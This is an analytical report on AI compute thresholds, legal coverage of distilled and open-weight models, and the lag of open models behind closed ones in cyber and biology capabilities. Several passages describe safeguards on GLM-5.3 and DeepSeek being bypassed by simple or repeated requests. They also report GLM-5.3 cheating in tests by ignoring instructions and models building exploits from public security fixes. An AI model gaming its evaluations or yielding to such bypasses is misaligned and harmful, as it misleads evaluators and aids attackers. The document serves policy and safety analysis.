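Two broad indices of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration. Three METR researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Test scores could then rise when loss barely changes, as they did with o3, and a drop in loss might not improve scores by as much. The capability indices are better evidence than loss for a threshold meant to track what models can do, and they don't yet justify multiplying the sixfold estimate by four or more.

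### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

A threshold can also miss an ability from the start. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. If an ability first appears in such a model, whether flagship or cheap, the model's training compute C is below a threshold T of 10^26, and the formula gives a negative time.

The disclosure can't be used to calculate g, because that would require the training compute of earlier Claude models with the same abilities. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of one year's models and gives no figures for individual models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some were well below 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their flagship models may still be above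 10^26 FLOPs.

McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. If the public compute figures for recent models are too high, researchers who rely on them attribute gains to compute that came from better methods, and therefore underestimate g.

The disclosure could also affect plans for international agreements. backslashN called it bad news for proposals such as Plan A, which would let developers publish their training methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If planners overestimated the compute needed by a factor of ten, such an agreement would lose about 2.1 years at g = 3, or 1.3 years at g = 6.

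Kaplan nevertheless thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the best methods look unimpressive until someone tries them at large scale. A company with many chips is therefore more likely to discover how to train a flagship model with few operations.

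Developers can also use efficiency gains to train stronger models instead of shrinking their training runs. In the thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 operations would easily cover that model, even though it did not cover most of the Claude models of 2026.

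### Using more computation after training

Using more compute on each task, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or tool use, can substitute for training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost substantially more to run.

If extra computation in use is worth m times as much training compute, the time until an ability drops below the threshold becomes

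t = ln(C/(m × T)) / ln(g)

With C at 10^26, T at 10^25 and m at 10, the answer is zero years. The threshold would otherwise have covered the ability for one or two years, but the compute needed for it falls to the threshold immediately. The full factor of ten is too high for a 2026 flagship model, which already reasons, but letting such a model work for even longer can have a similar effect.

Longer answers are a better substitute for extra training when people use the model less often. The model from the first section has 100 billion parameters and took 9 × 10^24 operations to train. If it generated 20,000 tokens for each question instead of 1,000, the extra 19,000 tokens would take 19,000 × 2 × 10^11, or 3.8 × 10^15, operations. Training a model with ten times the compute would take an extra 8.1 × 10^25 operations. Users would have to ask about 21 billion questions before the longer answers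 used as much compute as the extra training.

A popular chatbot might answer that many questions, so its provider has good reason to pay for more training. For someone planning a single serious attack, with a few thousand difficult questions to answer, longer reasoning is by far the cheaper way to get the same ability, provided it helps with the task.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began to grow faster around the time developers increased both inference compute and reinforcement learning. An index based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers may not have aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. The result is also consistent with some of the gains elsewhere coming from giving models more attempts or tools, although the test doesn't isolate that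 effect.

Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate probably includes some of this shift, because the highest-scoring models in their data were reasoning models. Part of the apparent fall in training compute may therefore be computation that has moved from training to use. Training compute drops below the threshold in either case, but the difference matters to an attacker, who still has to pay for the model's reasoning, and to a provider, who can limit how long the model works for each customer.

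Compute used to run a model also makes its training total harder to interpret. Two people can run the same model with very different amounts of compute, and it may be dangerous only with the larger amount. A regulator who knows a model's training compute still needs to know how much compute the testers let it use.

### Measurements that would settle the rate

A developer could measure g directly by training a series of models with this year's methods and finding the smallest one that matches last year's flagship. Dividing the flagship's training compute by that model's would give g for the year. The developer could then repeat the comparison with smaller models from last year to see whether the gain shrinks with scale. The models being compared would need the same inference compute budget, and the developer should report the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating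 training data separately.

Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the data. Some relevant evidence already exists, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Giving regulators confidential access would avoid that problem, but outside researchers could not check the result.

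None of the estimates above measures a dangerous ability. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the compute needed for hacking or biological work could fall faster or more slowly. On ExploitGym, the set of known software flaws, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same level in July as GPT-5.4 had in March. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate g from that four-month gap unless OpenAI discloses how much compute it used to train each model.

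## Which small models existing laws reach

Better training methods let dangerous models fall below a compute threshold, but whether a law covers such a model also depends on what the law counts as training and whether its duties apply to a model or to a company. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, the teacher, which might have a trillion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Someone then uses 3 × 10^24 operations to train a small model, the student, which might have 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, some or all of them generated by the teacher. The student scores high enough to enter a tier such as OpenAI's High.

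The student's own training compute is 30% of the European Union's threshold and 3% of the 10^26 operations that American laws use. If the teacher's developer also makes the student, it already has legal duties because of the teacher. An unrelated company that buys the teacher's outputs, or collects them without permission, may never have trained a model larger than the student.

### The European Union

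The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models released on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Their providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

Article 51 puts a model in this stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it sets no test score. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold,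 but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, still gave it as 10^25 in October.

The student's training run alone is too small to trigger the presumption. Recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. It does not mention the computation used to train that model, so on that wording the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations do not count toward the student's total.

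The teacher needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to write each token. The number of tokens it can write before the student reaches the threshold is

(10^25 − 3 × 10^24) / (2 × 10^12) = 3.5 × 10^12

or 35% of the student's training text. A developer running its own teacher could plausibly write that much. An outside company paying $50 per million tokens, GPT-6 Astra's launch price, would have to spend $175 million. The result also depends on the teacher's design. With fewer than 350 billion active parameters, the teacher could write all of the student's training text without taking the total past 10^25.

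The outside company would struggle even to do this calculation. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines describe how to estimate compute from the hardware or the model's architecture, and a customer of a hosted model usually knows neither.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then it has to document only its changes and the new data. The student has its own weights, so its maker is probably the provider of a new model and this rule doesn't apply.

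The one-third rule matters more for companies that start from open weights. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a company could use up to 1.3 × 10^24 more to train it in hacking and stay under a third. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out how much compute was used to train it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than the student's whole training run. The fraction is only an indicative test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that a smaller but more dangerous change counts.

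The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. They also include its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A cheap hosted model could reach that number more easily than an expensive flagship model, but an open-weight model that people download anonymously has no registered users.

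The Commission can use designation against either maker of the student model, but reaching a high-risk tier may not be enough to qualify the model. The Commission must find that it matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact, whereas a tier such as High is a fixed level of ability. By November 2026 OpenAI had several models at the higher Critical tier, so a student at High would have been clearly behind the most advanced models.

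The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 92 lets it investigate systemic risk only in models already in the stricter class. It may evaluate an ordinary model to check whether the provider meets the ordinary duties. To designate the student as a stricter-class model, the Commission would therefore need other evidence, such as published test results, and the student's maker has no duty to run the tests that would provide it.

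### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, that were trained using more than 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification, so a developer can't avoid the law by training one model in stages. But the student is a separate model, and the teacher's outputs are its training data, so its total stays at 3 × 10^24 operations no matter who trains it.

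That answer could change if the developer instead made the small model by deleting parts of the teacher's network and training the remainder to recover. The result is arguably a modified teacher, in which case the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations would count. Two small models with the same abilities could then get different legal treatment because of how they were made.

California's legislators deliberately excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, a change the California Assembly analysis lists among several made to address opponents' concerns. The state's first yearly recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to act on them.

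The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 had a clause for models like the student. Its definition of a frontier model also included models trained from a larger frontier model through "knowledge distillation", if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the definition of distillation, which covered using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

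Training the student would have cost close to the $5 million threshold. It takes about 2.1 million chip-hours, assuming, as before, that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That costs $4.2 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour and $6.3 million at $3. Because chips keep getting cheaper, similar students would soon have fallen below the threshold.

The clause would also have missed most outside companies that copied a model, because the law's duties fell on large developers. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), these were companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model. The teacher's developer would qualify because the teacher alone would cost about $280 million at $2 an hour, but a company whose only large compute expense was the student would not.

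New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar-cost test for models, and follows California in using thresholds of 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. The amended law doesn't cover the student model, whoever makes it.

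### The bills before Congress

The main federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". As in California, training a new model on text from a teacher model doesn't fit that description.

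Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

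The bill has three levels of duty, and a company must have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations to be at any of them:

- Any such company is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and report serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. It has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
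- A very large frontier developer must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety practices continuously. It has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every training run below 10^26 operations would have none of these duties. The spending tests therefore differ from Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger, which would cover a company based on its spending alone.

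The bill tells a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set the compute threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it from 10^26 or leave it there.

States might not be able to fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers over frontier AI's catastrophic risks, including rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If New York tried to restore its distillation clause, developers would probably argue that the federal law overrode it. The state could answer that a model below 10^26 operations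 isn't frontier AI under the federal definition, so the federal law doesn't apply to it.

A student model that the bill doesn't cover might also weaken the rules for its teacher. The bill treats help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available". If anyone can download a student that gives the same help, the teacher's developer could argue that the help is already public. The sponsors seem to have tried to prevent this, because a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information comes from a source other than a foundation model. But the two clauses use different wording, which leaves room for the argument.

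Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, starts from a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described it as a translation of the company's policy framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In that framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

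The framework places its obligations on developers, so they would apply to the teacher model's developer. They could also extend to the student model, depending on how the bill worded each duty. The unrelated company would have no obligations unless it had also trained a larger model and met one of the financial tests. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

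But the draft would make such a change difficult. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that it would override state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would then need another act of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

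### Whether a company's duties extend to its small models

Revenue and spending tests in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. They don't extend these duties to everything a large company makes, because nearly all of those duties are tied to frontier models. For example, Mayer Brown (2025) lists a published safety framework among the requirements for California's large developers, but the law requires that framework to cover only their frontier models.

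The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is just as narrow. It covers risks from a developer's use of a frontier model, which includes having the teacher write training data. But the harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model itself helps with a weapon, carries out an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If the student does any of these things, the definition doesn't apply. California and New York define catastrophic risk in much the same way.

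A developer's own promises may cover more models than the law does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers small models such as Luna. According to the California Legislature analysis, SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. California's attorney general could argue that this penalty applies to broken promises about small models. OpenAI could reply that it applies only to the parts of the framework about frontier models. Even if the attorney general won, OpenAI could later drop the promise from its framework. A company that makes only small models has no duty to publish a framework.

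The American frontier laws therefore let the developer of the student model release it, or publish its weights, without testing it for dangerous abilities. They also don't require the developer to secure the weights or report their theft. General laws on hacking and negligence still apply, but mostly after someone has been harmed. The same gap applies to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

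| Law or proposal | Covers a student made by the teacher's developer? | Covers a student made by an unrelated company? | Deciding clause | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | If the Commission designates it, or if synthetic data takes the total above 10^25 | Same, but the purchase of enough synthetic data is unlikely | Article 51, Annex XIII and recital 111 | The Commission to designate; the provider to notify it above 10^25 |
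| California's SB 53 | No | No | 10^26 definition of a frontier model | Nobody for the student |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Yes, if the compute cost more than $5 million | Only if the company had also spent more than $100 million in aggregate | Knowledge distillation | The large developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | No | No | 10^26 definition of a frontier model | Nobody for the student |
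| FRONTIER Act (pending) | No | No | 10^26 definition of a frontier model | Nobody for the student |
| Anthropic's framework, the basis of its draft bill | Possibly, through duties on the company | No, unless it has also trained a model above 10^25 and meets a money test | Definition of a covered developer | The covered developer |

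## How far open-weight models trail in dangerous capabilities

In hacking, the best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The lag in biology is much less certain.

Some of these open-weight models fall below the compute thresholds in current laws. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, little more than half the European Union's threshold. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is about eleven times the figure for Kimi K2.5. For a model like Kimi K2.5, defenders' main warning is the time between a closed model first showing an ability and the open-weight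 model matching it.

### How researchers compute a lag

Researchers pick a score, s, and compare the dates on which each kind of model first reached it:

lag(s) = (date an open model first reached s) − (date a closed model first reached s)

They then average the result over many scores or tests. The lag can depend heavily on what counts as reaching a score. In Epoch's data from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November, 153 days earlier, so the lag is about five months. But GPT-5 had come within two points of that score in August 2025, and its uncertainty range overlaps widely with Kimi K2.6's. If the two models count as equal, the lag is 256 days, or more than eight months.

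Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

Estimates of how far open models trail can be too low if test questions leak into the training data or developers train models on similar questions. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The gap on private tests is probably closer to what people would find on unfamiliar work. It may be somewhat too high, though, because testers who want to protect private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies,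 where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

Unreleased models also make the measured lag too short. If a developer has a model for d months before releasing it, and an open model matches it L months after release, the open model arrives L + d months after the ability first existed. For most defenders L is still the more useful number, because they can't use a model before it is released.

Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out what a model can do, can make the measured lag too long or too short. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long the hacking tasks they could complete would take a human. GPT-5.3-Codex's rating rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. If testers put more effort into closed models than open ones, the lag looks too long. An attacker might also put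 much more work into an open model than any tester did.

Old tests also become saturated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. But if researchers change the tests, they can't easily tell whether a change in the lag came from the models or the tests.

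### Tests of hacking

| Measurement | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several, up to early 2026 | About 5.7 |
| AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

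The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. In one, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a security flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

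AISI also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks by themselves. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

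In July, AISI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to repeat the network test on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

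The lag on this network depends on which result one uses. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so the lag measured from the first complete attack is less than four months. But an attacker who needs the attack to work most of the time would still have had to wait for a better open model.

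Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the most capable models at the harder task of exploiting known flaws. ExploitBench tests models on 41 such flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's overall score, which includes credit for partial progress, was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

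Z.ai improved on that within weeks with GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August and scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That figure comes from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, but Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled from its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's CyberGym result is less informative. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated.

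Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, says GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October instead, which gives March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An open model's lag at release is fixed, but the closed models it matches get older every month until a better open model replaces it.

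In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which Pogorelec (2026) describes as cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Testers therefore have to check how GLM-5.3 got an answer before they count it as evidence of skill.

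These open models also have weaker protections than closed ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's tasks but complied when asked again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the other tests also found weak safeguards in open models.

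### Tests of biology

There is much less public evidence on biology. AISI's comparison covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

General ability gives a rough, indirect estimate of the lag. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and released GPT-5 the following month. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored GPT-5 on Epoch's index in April 2026. If biological ability rises in step with general ability, an open-weight model reached the bottom of OpenAI's High tier about nine months after OpenAI did. But the two may not rise together, especially if a developer leaves biological texts out of the training data. OpenAI's High ratings in biology were also precautionary.

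OpenAI took a more direct approach in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers fine-tuned the model as a capable attacker might, training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not advance it much.

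That conclusion is now old, and gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Kimi K2.6. The method is still worth repeating, because testing only the published weights can miss what someone could achieve by training them further. Few outsiders could do that training on a model as large as Kimi K3.

### Who can run an open-weight model

Open-weight models can be large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Holding them would take 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a practical set-up would use 24 chips in three servers of eight. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, renting all 24 costs $48 to $72 an hour. Buying them at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost about $750,000, before electricity and networking.

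eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives GLM-5.3's size as 700 billion parameters. Its weights take up 350 gigabytes at the same compression, which fits on one eight-chip server that rents for $16 to $24 an hour. A criminal group could afford that for a few days, and so could a small security company. Very few people could run either model on a computer they own.

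Most users don't need to rent a server, because hosting companies sell open models by the token. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on a browser, presenting the work as a security exercise, and none of the hosting companies they used refused or intervened. A customer who was refused could switch to another host or rent a server.

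In August 2025, models that fit on one consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from no more than a year earlier. That is the newest figure for models of this size in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. Epoch's later scores suggest a similar lag. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 144.9 in February 2026, while OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. At four bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

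Both results concern general ability. The lag in hacking may be longer for models of this size, because a long attack requires a model to keep track of many steps and recover from its mistakes.

### Whether small models could already do what Mythos did

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because the model had found serious flaws that experts had missed for decades. The security startup AISLE soon reported that small open models could find some of the same flaws. If those models could find and exploit the flaws unaided, they would not have trailed Mythos in this capability at all, and Anthropic's restriction would have achieved little.

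In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE isolated the function that contained the flaw, explained where the function's input came from, and asked the models to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

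The models' results differed more on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system similar to FreeBSD. Gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole chain of errors, but Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as sound.

After publication, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then tested several models three times each on the vulnerable and repaired versions. All of them found the flaw in the vulnerable version every time, but only gpt-oss-120b recognised the repaired code as safe every time. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 wrongly reported a flaw in it every time.

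False alarms matter a lot when a model searches a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model finds all five but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces about 500 false alarms, or 100 for every real flaw. AISLE's models received the right function in advance, so they didn't have to search a whole program.

The smaller models also had help with the attack. AISLE told them which of FreeBSD's usual protections were missing, and they all chose a suitable technique. It then asked them how to deliver an attack of more than 1,000 bytes through a flaw that left room for about 304, which Mythos had done by splitting the attack across 15 messages. None of the smaller models proposed this, although some proposed other solutions, which AISLE did not run. Fort says the tests don't demonstrate that open models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

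AISLE later gave small models less help. In its *System Over Model*, a simple program fed them a whole codebase without telling them where to look. The models found the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated tests, as well as new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence that cheap models can help find flaws, provided software around them divides up the code and filters the results. AISLE builds such software, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model.

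Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. On an index of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch found the improvement in finding flaws harder to judge. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked networking tool, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious than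 from finding more flaws.

AISLE's and Epoch's results are compatible. In April 2026, small open models could already do part of the work of finding flaws, but there is no good evidence that they could turn those flaws into sophisticated attacks by themselves. The lag in exploitation therefore matters most for an attack.

### The lag and the time it takes to repair software

Mozilla and Google update Firefox and Chrome every week, so a lag of six and a half months gives them about 28 updates, which is ample time to fix a flaw that a closed model has found. Many other systems take longer to fix. To repair 95% of them before an open model matches the closed one, their owners would have to fix half of the remaining systems every 46 days if the lag is six and a half months, or every 28 days if it is four months.

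But an attacker may not need a model that can find the flaw, because the fix can reveal it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update containing it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

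An attacker's open model can be many months behind the defenders' closed one and still be good enough for a flaw like this. With weekly updates, a fix can be public for several days before users receive it, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days. As defenders get better at finding and fixing flaws, they publish more of these clues.

The experiment was harder than it looks from the price. Ament and his colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of a realistic test environment. Attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Defenders can also shorten the gap without better models, by keeping a fix private until the update is ready or by moving it from testing to release faster.

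Lambert cites late-October reports that specialists who respond to cyber attacks were under strain, and expects the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

### Whether the gap is widening or closing

Measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since January 2025, when the release of DeepSeek-R1 brought it to its lowest point. The lag may have narrowed in hacking but not in general ability, or the results may differ because of the choice of tests.

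The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The highest score on Epoch's index was about 159 in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. The best closed models therefore gained about 15 points in under seven months, compared with about 9 in the eight months before April. At the faster pace, an open model four months behind would trail by more points.

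AISI's figures also don't cover the most important case, the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before that jump, and AISI says this result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. A lag calculation leaves out any level that no open model has reached, so a large jump by closed models doesn't show up in the average until an open model catches up.

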